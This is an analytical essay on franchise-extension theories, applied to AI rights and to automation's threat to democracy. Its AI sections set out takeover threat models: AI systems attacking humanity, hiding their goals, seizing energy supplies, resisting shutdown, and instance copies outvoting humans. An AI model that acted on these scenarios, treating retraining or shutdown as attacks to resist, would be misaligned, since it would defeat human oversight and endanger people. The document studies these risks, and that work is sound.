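People who can force a government to hold elections by threatening revolt could use the same threat to demand good government directly. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, therefore asks why they need elections. He raises this question against Acemoglu and Robinson, in whose model an unelected ruler with the median income would choose the same taxes as the voters. His answer is that elections signal to people when to act together.

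In his model a ruler has an amount v to divide in each period and keeps whatever the citizens don't get. Protesting costs a citizen c, and the ruler falls if at least k citizens protest. Everyone discounts the future by a factor δ. Two conditions have to hold:

- The ruler must do better by sharing every period than by taking everything once and falling. This limits the citizens' total to δv.
- Each citizen must normally receive at least c(1 − δ)/δ, or protesting to get it back isn't worth the cost.

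If v is 100 and δ is 0.9, the citizens can get up to 90 between them. A citizen who would lose 18 by protesting will protest only if he normally receives at least 2 per period.

In Fearon's model, people protest even when the ruler has robbed somebody else, because they expect that if they stay at home now, nobody will help them when he robs them. A citizen who gained from the theft may also join in, since he can't trust the ruler to go on favouring him.

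In a large country, though, people mostly see only how they have been treated, and a small protest may go unnoticed. Fearon shows that citizens then get nothing from any arrangement that avoids revolts. A fixed election date solves this, because everyone can see on the same day that the ruler has cancelled the vote. Voters also learn from the election result how many others are unhappy. A defeated ruler leaves because staying would bring on a revolt, so the citizens don't have to revolt. Little, Tucker and LaGatta (2013), in *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power*, similarly find that citizens who know enough about one another's preferences to coordinate can make leaders respect election results.

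A general dislike of dictatorship is therefore not much of a threat to a ruler. Enough people must be able to bring the government down, at a sacrifice they are willing to make. They must be getting something from the present system that is worth defending. They also need a breach that all of them can see, and each must believe that the others will act. The ruler must expect to lose more by falling than it could take beforehand.

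Several of these were missing in France in 1851. Fearon says that the worst-off would not fight just to restore the old regime. Few Paris workers fought for the Assembly, which had taken away their votes with the law of 1850. The *Statistique électorale* attributes much of the public's coldness towards the Assembly to that law.

The model also allows an outcome like Louisiana's, in which the ruler satisfies a group large enough to depose the ruler and gives everyone else nothing. White voters could expect to keep their own rights after Black voters had lost theirs, so they had no selfish reason to resist. The new tests also did not mention race. Fearon thinks that subtle fraud and gradual restrictions are the weak point of self-enforcing democracy, because people may disagree about whether anything serious has happened. Outside observers can help. He cites Susan Hyde's study of Armenia's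 2003 presidential election, in which the incumbent's vote share was almost 6 per cent lower at polling stations with monitors.

The theory is hard to test because a threat that works is never carried out. Fearon points out that the share of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half between 1989 and 1992, too quickly for slow changes in income or culture to explain. People may have learned from their neighbours how to coordinate. But the Soviet Union was also withdrawing support from governments that had depended on it, which would have encouraged protesters whether or not elections solve the problem he describes.

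### Voters who can't revolt or strike

A 95-year-old in a nursing home and a severely disabled person who needs constant care can do little to bring down a government, but both usually keep the vote in stable democracies. Pensioners in general are a weaker example, because there are many of them and they vote in large numbers. As early as 1874, a French law automatically put men on the municipal register if they paid a local tax in labour, and it included residents who had stopped paying because of their age or health.

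Some people with no leverage have even gained the vote. Spain restored the vote to about 100,000 people with intellectual disabilities in 2018, and Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a similar exclusion from voting in 2019. Theories based on the excluded group's own threats cannot account for these cases.

One possibility is that these people have powerful allies. Age and disability affect families of every class and party, so a legislature that denied the vote to the very old would be denying it to its members' parents and, later, to the members themselves. Doepke and Tertilt's argument about fathers and daughters is similar. But allies can lose interest, as the federal government did in the South. Relatives may also want someone to be safe and looked after without caring much whether she votes.

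The general rule may protect frail voters instead. To remove them, a government would need an age limit or a test of competence, and healthy voters might worry that a later rule would exclude them too. Louisiana's history partly supports this idea. Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*, which summarises research by Luke Keele, William Cubbison and Ismail White, reports that the state quickly changed rules that had removed white voters as well. But the state then found ways to spare white voters while still excluding Black ones. *Suppressing Black Votes*, by Keele and his colleagues, documents its later use of an "understanding clause", which let local officials decide whether an applicant had interpreted a passage of the constitution properly.

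France also barred serving soldiers from voting throughout the Third Republic, from the 1870s to 1940, while civilians kept their votes. Soldiers had weapons, so actual power doesn't guarantee a vote either. People seem to risk little by breaking a general rule when the line is clear and most of them are sure they will stay on the right side of it. Nobody can be sure of avoiding old age or disability.

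The third explanation is that people sincerely believe every adult citizen should have a vote. The changes in Spain and Germany are good evidence for it, because it is hard to see what any party gained from them. But this belief protects only the people its holders count as members. Spain and Germany called themselves democracies for decades while excluding the people these changes enfranchised. Bateman calculates that in 1910, when French politicians regarded "universal suffrage" as sacred, France had 11 million electors and more than 15 million adult nationals without a vote, most of them women.

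I suspect that much of the difference between the groups comes from how far their votes threatened the elite's power, though none of these sources tests this. An elite risks little by acting on principle when the votes in question hardly ever affect who governs. An extra 100,000 voters will seldom do so in a country of Spain's size. In Louisiana, Black voters in 1896 outnumbered all the white men on the register of 1900, and could have decided who ran the state.

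### How long a right has outlasted its leverage

A voting right can outlast the leverage that won it if the elite has little to gain from removing it, or if people who still have leverage would notice an attack on it and expect to be next. Sincere belief in the right strengthens both protections, but these cases don't show that belief alone can protect it from an elite with a lot to gain. France in the 1870s comes closest, but the republicans who defended male suffrage there were also winning elections.

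Poorer Frenchmen lost their votes less than two years after the army defeated the Paris workers in June 1848. In Mississippi, 13 years passed between the end of federal protection in 1877 and the constitution that excluded most Black voters. In Louisiana, it took 21 years. These figures overstate how long the right lasted in practice, because fraud and violence had made the vote worth much less well before the law took it away. French male suffrage lasted nearly 70 years after the defeat of the Commune, but workers soon recovered some leverage as strikers and conscripts, so only the first few years test whether voting rights can survive without force behind them. Frail and disabled people have kept their votes for much longer, though in societies where most other voters could still work, strike and protest.

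The cases suggest that a large group whose votes threaten the people in power will keep its voting rights for a couple of decades at most after losing its leverage. They can't be used to estimate how long a right would last if an entire population lost its leverage at once, because that has never happened. A lost right can also take a long time to recover. Most Black adults in Louisiana did not regain the vote until after 1965, when the federal government again sent officials to the South to register voters.

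## Would humans grant standing to AI systems?

The elites who extended the vote in the nineteenth century could arrest an excluded labourer or raise his wages, but they couldn't change what he wanted or replace him overnight with someone more obedient. The owner of an AI system can do both, and often profits from doing so.

Nobody designed the franchise theories for such a group, so applying them to AI systems is an inference.

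### Lasting and brief bargaining power

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a group that always threatens the elite gets regular payments, while a group that is seldom dangerous refuses to settle for less than the vote. AI systems could gain bargaining power by becoming hard to do without. If the model applies to them, how long that power lasts matters as much as how great it is.

If banks and hospitals depended on certain AI systems every day and had no substitute, humans would have a continuing reason to give those systems what they asked for, perhaps computing time for their own projects, and neither side would need a law. But if a developer were going to replace a system within a year, and the system had goals reaching beyond that date, promises about later years would be worth little to it, because nobody would need its work by then. It would do better to seek a right that a court would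 enforce after the system was no longer useful.

AI systems that seek rights may not get them, because an elite in the revolt model concedes only when it has no better option, and humans usually have one. Salib and Goldstein call a system low-powered if humans can reliably control it, however much its goals conflict with theirs. Their example is GPT-4, which people could turn off instantly. Current systems are far more capable, so whether humans can reliably control them has to be checked again for each generation. Wherever humans have that control, the revolt model predicts no concessions. An owner may even gain by replacing a system. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than one with 80 per cent overlap.

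The theories about workers and soldiers also give little reason to expect humans to grant AI systems the vote. American frontier states used the vote to attract settlers who could have gone elsewhere. An AI system runs where its owner puts it, so a region short of AI labour has reason to offer the owner cheap electricity rather than give the system a vote. Governments that exchanged votes for military service needed men to fight willingly, whereas a developer can try to train an AI system to be willing. The exception would be work whose quality humans can't easily check, because it might be worth paying a system to do that work well.

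### A conflict that neither side can promise to avoid

Salib and Goldstein study AI systems of moderate power, roughly as capable as humans, whose goals differ from ours. These systems need only behave as if they were pursuing goals and responding to incentives; they don't have to be conscious.

In their first game, humans and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. A human attack means shutting the systems down, retraining them or taking total control of them. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are illustrative:

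| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace gives the largest total, but each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two sides acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

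Humans and AI systems can't escape their conflict by signing a peace treaty, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear a case and perhaps no surviving victim to bring one. Threatening AI systems with punishment doesn't help either, since they already expect the worst.

Salib and Goldstein model a law against deleting AI systems, or changing their goals without consent, as a transfer from humans to the systems. Humans still make the systems work for them, but the systems now get a payoff of 1,500 when they obey, compared with 1,000 if they fight. Humans get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they leave the systems alone. The arrangement is stable because neither side gains by changing its behavior. Oddly, humans would be less safe if they stopped exploiting the systems, because the systems could then get 5,000 by attacking.

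It is also fragile, because the systems must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000, which requires a total above 4,000. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such law can keep the peace.

The deeper problem is that this kind of protection burdens humans every day, so AI systems have reason to expect humans to withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. The English poor had the same problem with promises of cheaper bread. If humans also expect AI systems to grow stronger, humans have a motive to attack them while they still can.

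The argument depends on the starting payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, peace would be stable without any rights for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model is better suited to testing a remedy than to predicting war.

### How trade could make peace worth keeping

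Their remedy is to let AI systems make enforceable contracts. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Today its owner could forbid the deal or take the computing time, and the buyer could refuse to provide it.

Contracts need the other private-law rights to support them. Without property rights, an AI system couldn't keep what it earned. It would also need tort rights, which let the victim of a harm sue for compensation, because an offer from a buyer who is free to destroy the seller is effectively a threat.

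In the second game, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. An attack ends the game, but trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful attack yields.

This solves the commitment problem differently from the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite keeps its promise because it has handed over control of taxes. In Salib and Goldstein's, humans still control the law but keep their promise because they would lose future trade by breaking it. That is why the published article calls political rights for AI systems "probably superfluous". If AI systems used the vote mainly to claim a share of public spending, humans would lose what AI systems gained, so a promise of the vote would be no more believable than a promise of protection.

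The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains. Salib and Goldstein suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed. But discounted gains have a limited total, however long trade continues. (This calculation and the next use their payoffs but are not theirs.) For trade to be worth more than 5,000, each trade must be worth at least 99.94 per cent as much as the one before. If the two sides trade daily, they can discount the future by about 20 per cent a year. If they trade once a year, they can discount it by only about 0.06 per cent a year.

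A risk that trade will end has the same effect. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakdown after each trade, the two sides can expect about 1,000 trades, worth a total of 3,000 to each side, and either would gain more by attacking. If both knew the date of the last trade, each would want to attack just before it, and the other would expect this.

Even when trade is worth more than war, mutual attack remains a possible outcome, because nobody wants to be the only one who kept the peace. How much trust peace requires depends on how much trade is worth:

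| Total value of peaceful trade to each side | Highest chance of attack at which a side still prefers peace |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9 per cent |
| 6,000 | 50 per cent |
| 10,000 | 83 per cent |

Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. Giving up free AI labor at that stage would show that humans meant to cooperate. This is sensible advice, but as a prediction it conflicts with Parliament's record of refusing reform in the calm 1850s and passing it after the disorder of 1866. An elite that waits for danger would grant these rights when trust is hardest to establish.

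### Objections to peace through trade

Trade protects humans only while they have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans will stay better than machines at any task indefinitely, and rely instead on comparative advantage. For example, an AI system that exists to find prime numbers and is short of computer chips could maintain its own servers better than people can. But planning repairs would use chips that could be finding primes, so the system would gain by paying people to do the repairs.

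If the system is short of energy instead, the argument fails, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein say the system would then have an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". So the safety of the arrangement depends on which resource is scarce, which neither side chooses and a single invention could change.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but the people in them all had similar abilities, and none could expect to stop needing the others.

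Rights could also make AI systems more dangerous by letting them grow rich. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful system without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. They would also impose duties on AI systems, such as a ban on improving their own abilities without human oversight, with penalties heavy enough to deter violations. The first reply depends on the assumption that conflict is nearly certain without rights. If the chance is instead one in twenty, granting rights can remove much less risk, and may add some by making the systems richer.

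In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett defends a similar policy because systems without rights, he argues, have every reason to hide their goals. He compares a paperclip-making AI that can legally buy paperclips with one that can't. The first has no need to steal, and stealing would put it at risk of deactivation. A commenter answers that this is like giving money to burglars so that they don't need to break in. Whatever the law forbids, a system that would gain by doing it will look for ways to do so, even if it can already own property.

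Barnett's reply draws on Fearon's work on war, which holds that rational opponents fight because bargaining fails, not just because they want different things. The strongest point in the exchange is the commenter's answer that bargaining can't prevent a harm that benefits the perpetrator only if it stays secret, and that a system that announced such a harm in order to bargain over it would be committing extortion. Humans mostly obey laws even when they could get away with breaking them, and nobody has shown that AI systems would do the same. Private-law rights therefore remove some motives for conflict but don't make policing unnecessary.

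### Who would gain from AI rights

Rivalry within an elite helps outsiders when one faction gains by letting them in. Humans are divided over AI. When a company shuts down a system that might resist, the company gets the benefit and everyone else bears most of the risk. On Salib and Goldstein's account, contract rights for AI systems would therefore make the public safer, but the companies that own the systems would lose valuable property.

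The companies might be expected to win because they are few and well organised, but the philosopher Jimmy Licon expects organised interests to favour AI rights. In *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights*, a 2026 essay for Mises Wire, he argues that developers, advocacy groups and professional associations could profit from favourable rules for AI companions and synthetic family members, while taxpayers would each bear a small share of the costs.

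Both predictions can be right, because they concern different rights. A company that sells AI companions would gain if the law treated them as family, for example by allowing bereavement leave when one is deleted. But it would lose if a companion could sue the company or leave with its own earnings.

Companies' behaviour in court fits this pattern. In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) describe how Character.AI, when sued over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy, argued that users had a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's speech and that product-liability law didn't apply because the chatbot was a service. The judge accepted neither argument in May 2025. OpenAI also pleaded free speech in a similar case, while maintaining that it offers ChatGPT "as is". Both companies wanted protection for themselves and their products with as little responsibility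 as possible, not rights that an AI system could use against them.

*Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) discusses an argument for AI rights as a counterweight to the concentration of corporate power over AI. A party hostile to the large AI companies might take up that cause, much as the Swedish Liberals allied with the Social Democrats against the Conservatives.

Governments may also compete. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that Delaware, which earns a good part of its revenue from registering companies, is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run entirely by itself. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) points out that American companies have accumulated many of the rights of persons, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. An AI system in charge of a company could exercise all of these rights,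 which would give it some political influence without a vote and without any legislature having decided that it should have it.

Licon also explains why the parties might take sides for reasons unrelated to the truth. A single voter's opinion about machine consciousness has almost no effect on policy, so a voter loses nothing by being wrong but does lose something by disagreeing with friends and allies. On a question that evidence can't yet settle, people will tend to believe what their side believes. The argument is theoretical and has no data on AI behind it, but it suggests that AI rights could quickly go from a fringe cause to one party's cause, which the other party would then oppose on principle.

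At that stage, parties would be seeking human votes. Many people already mourn deleted chatbots or regard chatbots as partners, and these people can vote. AI systems would then have allies inside the elite, as frail and disabled voters do. Those allies might mainly want their companions kept running, which doesn't require giving AI systems the vote.

### The dispute over personhood

Polling suggests the public is open to some legal rights for AI but wary of the systems that might hold them. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on developing it. One in five thought some AI systems were already sentient. The survey is three years old and asked about rights in general, so it is weak evidence of whether people today would support letting AI systems make contracts or vote. Barnett, who wants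 AI systems to have broad freedoms, concedes this would probably be very unpopular at first.

Modern legal systems give many rights to foreigners, women and the lower classes, who had few under the Code of Hammurabi. Optimists cite this long trend, but every group in it was human, and anyone who looks only at groups that gained rights will find progress. Salib and Goldstein point to the treatment of animals as a less encouraging precedent. Many animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal, and consumers won't bear even small costs to stop it.

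Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of AI personhood to develop through legal analogy, since judges can use the rights already extended to corporations as a precedent. If so, AI systems could gain private-law rights without any great change in values, as corporations did.

Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood as of 2026. Utah's 2024 law bars personhood for AI along with animals, plants, land and bodies of water, so it was partly a response to campaigns for the rights of nature. A later legislature can repeal these laws because they are ordinary statutes. They also show that an elite can refuse standing to a group before it has any bargaining power.

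Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, want that refusal to be general. They distinguish natural personhood, which humans have in their own right, from juristic personhood, which the law gives to bodies such as companies because it is useful. In their view, natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can have good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind, partly because the systems increasingly work as swarms. They also reject juristic personhood for AI systems because they expect the systems to use almost any right to obtain more.

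*AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, by Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon, answers one objection to AI rights, the fear that a system with a right to exist could not lawfully be shut down. Alexander and Simon reply that courts routinely balance rights against one another. They distinguish deleting a system permanently, which such a right might prevent, from suspending it while storing its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its current state. They argue that the law could allow suspension in almost every case that matters for safety, subject to regular review. They compare a system that has rights and cooperates to a suspect who comes in peacefully, and a system without rights to a minefield.

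The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Alexander and Simon don't think that today's language models qualify as natural persons, and they don't advocate building systems that would. They disagree with Hoel about what rights do. Hoel sees a right as freedom from control, so people give up some control with every right they grant to AI. Alexander and Simon think rights come with procedures for limiting them, as when police detain a person who has rights.

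Alexander and Simon have the stronger argument on suspension, since people have rights and can still be detained. But police can detain a suspect because the state is stronger than the suspect and there is only one of him. A wealthy AI system with good lawyers and copies in several countries would be much harder to suspend. Hoel and Aguirre's fear that rights will accumulate is also reasonable given the Delaware proposal, although corporations have held extensive rights for more than a century without gaining the vote.

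Hoel and Aguirre also recommend building AI systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. No theory of the franchise covers a case where the elite can decide whether the excluded group will be able to suffer, and so can prevent the group's moral claim from arising.

### Systems that want what their makers choose

Developers influence what AI systems ask for as well as what they can do. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical public debate about robot rights in which many of the robots argue for their own sentience because people trained or asked them to. A company could equally train its systems to deny that they want anything. Either way, a request or the lack of one is poor evidence of what the system needs. Parliament could learn something about working men from the Chartists' petitions because it hadn't written them.

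Barnett argues that property rights would cost humans little if AI systems turned out to share human goals, because the systems could give their income back to the humans they were aligned with. But a perfectly obedient system would vote as its owner wished, so the owner of a thousand systems would have a thousand extra votes. Making AI systems obedient therefore doesn't make it safe to give them the vote, and if they were independent, humans would have no assurance that the systems would vote with them on anything.

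### One million voters and two million copies

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* observes that the principle of "one person, one vote" assumes that persons cannot be mass-produced. It raises a similar problem about free speech, because AI systems with a protected right to speak could flood public debate at almost no cost.

Suppose a country has one million adult voters and one AI system that runs as two million instances, or simultaneous copies. If each instance has a vote, the system holds two-thirds of the three million votes. Even if every human voted the same way, they could still lose by two to one. If seats were proportional to votes, the system's representatives would also have the two-thirds majority that many constitutions require for an amendment.

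If the law counts the system as one voter, it has one vote in 1,000,001. Only the definition of a voter differs between the two counts. Salib and Goldstein's model supports counting the system as one voter, because they argue that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. But copies that have worked for different people for a year may have different memories and aims, and there is no agreed test for when two copies have become two voters.

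Far fewer votes could decide an election. If humans split 52 to 48, the margin is 40,000 votes, so 40,001 instances voting together could reverse the result while making up less than 4 per cent of the electorate. A limit that keeps AI systems in a small minority therefore protects human majorities only when humans are not closely divided.

The number of instances also depends on how much hardware someone is willing to pay for. If the number doubled every week, a single instance would become more than one million in 20 weeks, well within one parliamentary term. A party could rent computers to run more instances before polling day and end the rental afterwards.

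### Limits on copying and on votes

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce. Citing the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, they warn that copying without oversight could quickly produce an AI population many times larger than the human one. Their proposal would restrict a freedom that the US Supreme Court has called "one of the basic civil rights of man". If AI systems had equal votes, a lasting human majority would require some limit on copying.

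The alternative is to limit the votes and leave copying alone. The options below are inferences from the arithmetic:

- Copies could share one vote. Each of the two million instances would then have one two-millionth of a vote, and making more would gain nothing. But a developer could train two million slightly different systems and claim that none is a copy of another.
- A new instance could wait 18 years for its vote, as a child does. This would stop a party from creating voters for the next election, but a party or company that planned far enough ahead could still create them for a later one.
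- AI systems could hold a fixed share of votes, say 10 per cent. In the example they would have about 111,000, enough to decide any election in which humans were split more evenly than 55.6 to 44.4.

All three require a trustworthy register of AI systems. Hoel and Aguirre propose registration for a different reason, to stop owners from using AI systems to avoid liability. A register would help, but the government that kept it could decide which systems counted, much as Louisiana's officials decided who had understood the constitution.

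### Which grades of standing are likely

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can confer piece by piece. The theories suggest humans would grant standing to AI systems this way, because the causes that could produce one grade of standing don't produce the next.

Humans are likely to protect AI systems from cruelty where this is inexpensive, for example by banning gratuitous abuse or requiring that retired systems be stored instead of deleted. People attached to their AI companions would support such rules, and few people would lose by them. Protections that made AI labour much more expensive are unlikely to last, because humans would bear the expense every day, and their treatment of farm animals suggests they would not keep accepting it.

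Limited private-law rights are also fairly likely, though they may not be granted to AI systems themselves. Businesses will want the contracts that AI agents negotiate to be enforceable, and at least one state is considering a type of company that an AI agent could run. Salib and Goldstein also propose a more demanding right, which would let AI systems hold property against their own owners. This is much less likely while humans can shut the systems down. It becomes more likely if humans come to depend on systems they can't replace, and if enough people think they would do better by trading with AI systems than by fighting them. Existing laws against AI personhood would slow this down but probably not stop it.

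None of the mechanisms makes a vote for AI systems likely soon. If AI systems had lasting bargaining power, they would win concessions without a vote. Brief bargaining power might create a demand for one, but humans would have easier ways to respond. Parties that could predict how the systems would vote would block one another's attempts to enfranchise them. Even *Personhood for digital minds is good*, which favours AI rights, supports market rights and liability but leaves voting rights for "further consideration". The most plausible route is indirect. AI-run companies could acquire money and influence, a party could come to depend on both, and a change in values could make exclusion look arbitrary, as happened with the exclusion of women in Switzerland between 1959 and 1971.

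If humans gave AI systems the vote, they might be unable to reverse the decision. In the country with one million humans and two million instances, a law to remove the instances from the register would need some of their votes.

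## Would a human elite with automated workers and soldiers keep democracy?

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, asked what would happen to democracy if machines could do every job. He applied Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites share power to a world that no longer needs human labour.

On that account, industry made democracy easier for elites to accept. A car factory is harder for voters to divide among themselves than a landlord's estate, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefited from the schools that voters wanted. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities, armies depended on conscripts, and a stoppage in one industry could halt several others.

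Full automation would undo most of this. A strike has no force if nobody needs the strikers' work, and neither does refusing to serve in the army if machines do the fighting. If machines could also break up crowds, revolt would be much less threatening. Meanwhile, democracy would cost the elite more. Many people would live on welfare payments and want larger ones, the rich could hardly claim to have earned their wealth by working, and spending on education would no longer give owners a more productive workforce.

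Garfinkel also noted that states have existed for about 5,000 years, that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries, and that other two-century trends have reversed. He estimated a chance of about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, provided that people and states still exist. He based this estimate on a handful of examples and didn't count how often two-century trends go on to last much longer.

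His economic argument doesn't depend on the forecast. But it was an early argument, and it left open what an elite would do during automation, while workers could still revolt. Economists have since modelled that choice, other writers have compared automated economies with oil states, and there is now some evidence about how AI surveillance affects protest.

### Why automation can make revolt more likely

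*Automation and Repression*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, models the elite's choice with two groups, workers who live on wages and owners who live on income from capital, such as machines. Production consists of many tasks, each of which either a machine or a worker can do. The level of automation is the share of tasks that machines do, and as it rises, a smaller share of national income goes to wages.

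Left alone, firms automate until a machine costs as much as a worker, which also maximizes the country's output. Workers as a group would earn more with less automation, while owners as a group would earn more if automation went further, because total output would fall slightly but wages would fall by more.

Owners also have to consider revolt, which takes everything from them if it succeeds. A worker who stays out of the revolt keeps a wage, w. A worker who joins gives up the wage and bears a further cost, c, but if the revolt succeeds, gets a reward, b, which represents the satisfaction of having taken part. The model makes this reward proportional to the owners' income per worker, so it grows as the owners get richer.

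A revolt succeeds only if enough people join, and nobody knows exactly how many that is. Each worker has a slightly different impression of the state's strength and joins if the state looks weak enough. A worker who is exactly undecided can't tell whether the others are more or less willing to join than she is, so every turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely to her. She is undecided only if the chance of success times b equals w + c, so she must put that chance at (w + c)/b.

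If w is 3, c is 1 and b is 5, then (w + c)/b is 80 per cent. She thinks success is that likely only if the state she is undecided about falls when more than 20 per cent of people turn out. Any weaker state falls and any stronger one survives. If every level of strength between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, the state survives 80 per cent of the time, so its chance of survival is also (w + c)/b.

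If automation lowers the wage to 2 and raises the reward to 6, the state's chance of survival drops from 80 to 50 per cent. A single firm's machines hardly change this risk, so no firm has a reason to consider it, and firms automate more than is safe for owners as a group. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking the Swing riots of 1830 to labour-saving threshing machines, which is at least consistent with this part of the model.

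### Limiting machines, sharing income or repressing

A state that serves the owners can respond by limiting automation, taxing incomes to pay for public services that rebels would lose, or using repression.

Rulers have sometimes limited automation. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly rewarded an engineer who could move heavy columns cheaply but refused to use the invention, because the poor needed the work. Elizabeth I gave a similar reason for rejecting a knitting machine. In the model, a state with no other tool for preventing revolt restricts machines heavily. Any rise in the owners' income raises the reward for revolt in the same proportion, and the added danger offsets their gain. The state therefore chooses the level of automation that makes total wages highest.

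Redistribution allows more automation, but it costs owners more as automation spreads. If £1 of public spending is worth £3 to workers, the best tax rate for owners is 37.5 per cent when wages make up 60 per cent of national income. The rate rises towards 50 per cent as wages disappear, because public services then have to provide workers' entire reason not to revolt.

Repression costs a share R of national output, which pays for soldiers, police and surveillance, and a revolt still succeeds with probability χ (chi). R stays the same however far wages fall. If R is 20 per cent, repression takes half of the owners' income when they receive 40 per cent of output, but only a fifth when they receive all of it.

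Repression becomes the better choice for owners as capital grows, because more capital leads to more automation, which makes it more expensive to buy workers off and cheaper, relative to the owners' income, to repress them. With full automation, R at 20 per cent and χ at 5 per cent, owners who repress can expect to keep 76 per cent of output (0.95 × 0.80). If the reward for revolt is twice the owners' income per worker, owners who redistribute pay a 50 per cent tax and still face a one-in-four chance of losing everything, so they can expect to keep only 37.5 per cent.

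A country may repress from the start, or it may redistribute for years and switch to repression once it has enough capital. After that, owners no longer need to keep wages up, and they automate past the point at which output is highest. Acemoglu and colleagues also let firms invent new tasks for people to do, but this does not change how redistribution compares with repression.

The exception is when the threat of revolt is weak enough for owners to meet it with transfers that cost them less than repression would. The paper's assumptions leave little room for this, because they exclude cases in which transfers would remove the danger completely. Under those assumptions, with χ at 5 per cent and full automation, owners can prefer redistribution only if repression would cost more than about 47 per cent of output. The paper's own examples of this choice assume a cost of 60 to 80 per cent. Governments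 normally spend far less than that on soldiers and police, though R could also include the damage that repression does to an economy.

The exception is more plausible without that restriction. If the reward for revolt were only 0.6 times the owners' income per worker, a 20 per cent tax would give workers as much as a successful revolt, and owners would keep 80 per cent of output instead of 76. (The 47 per cent figure and this last example follow from the model's equations but are not in the paper.)

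### When owners would back a coup

Acemoglu and colleagues then suppose that the country starts as a democracy. Workers are the majority and set the highest tax rate that is feasible, which has a limit because owners can hide their capital or move it abroad. Owners can pay the tax, or they can overthrow the government and repress, at the same cost R and with the same remaining risk χ. As the economy approaches full automation, democracy leaves them 1 − t of output, where t is the highest feasible tax rate, and a coup leaves them (1 − χ)(1 − R). They therefore back a coup when

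t > 1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R).

With χ at 5 per cent, the result depends on R as follows:

| Cost of repression (R) | Highest feasible tax rate at which owners still accept democracy |
|---|---|
| 40 per cent of output | 43 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 5 per cent | about 10 per cent |
| Nothing | 5 per cent |

Owners would accept a tax limit at Britain's 1927 level of nearly 19 per cent if repression cost 20 per cent of output, but not if it cost 5 per cent.

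These thresholds apply only once capital earns almost everything. If owners receive 40 per cent of output and R is 20 per cent, repression would cost them half their income, so they would accept a tax of roughly 50 per cent to avoid it. A democracy with a tax rate of 35 per cent could therefore be safe at first but in danger later, as capital's share of output rises, even if its voters never demand a higher rate.

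Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI may itself reduce R. The political scientist Carles Boix explains why this is likely in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021). A dictator rarely knows who really supports him. Repressing people indiscriminately is expensive and provokes a backlash, whereas a government that can identify its opponents can act against them alone. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017.

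The best evidence also comes from China, where Martin Beraja and colleagues studied how local governments responded to protests. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) reports their findings that these governments bought facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases reduced unrest and led to further innovation in surveillance. In the model, cheaper surveillance makes owners turn against democracy at a lower tax rate.

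*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It gives three reasons: hostile AI agents can attack a government from a distance, criminal penalties don't deter software, and automation produces more redundant and disaffected citizens. In the model this would raise χ. If a repressive government had a one-in-five chance of falling, owners would accept a tax of up to 24 per cent even if R were only 5 per cent. But hostile agents could attack a democracy just as easily, which weakens the argument.

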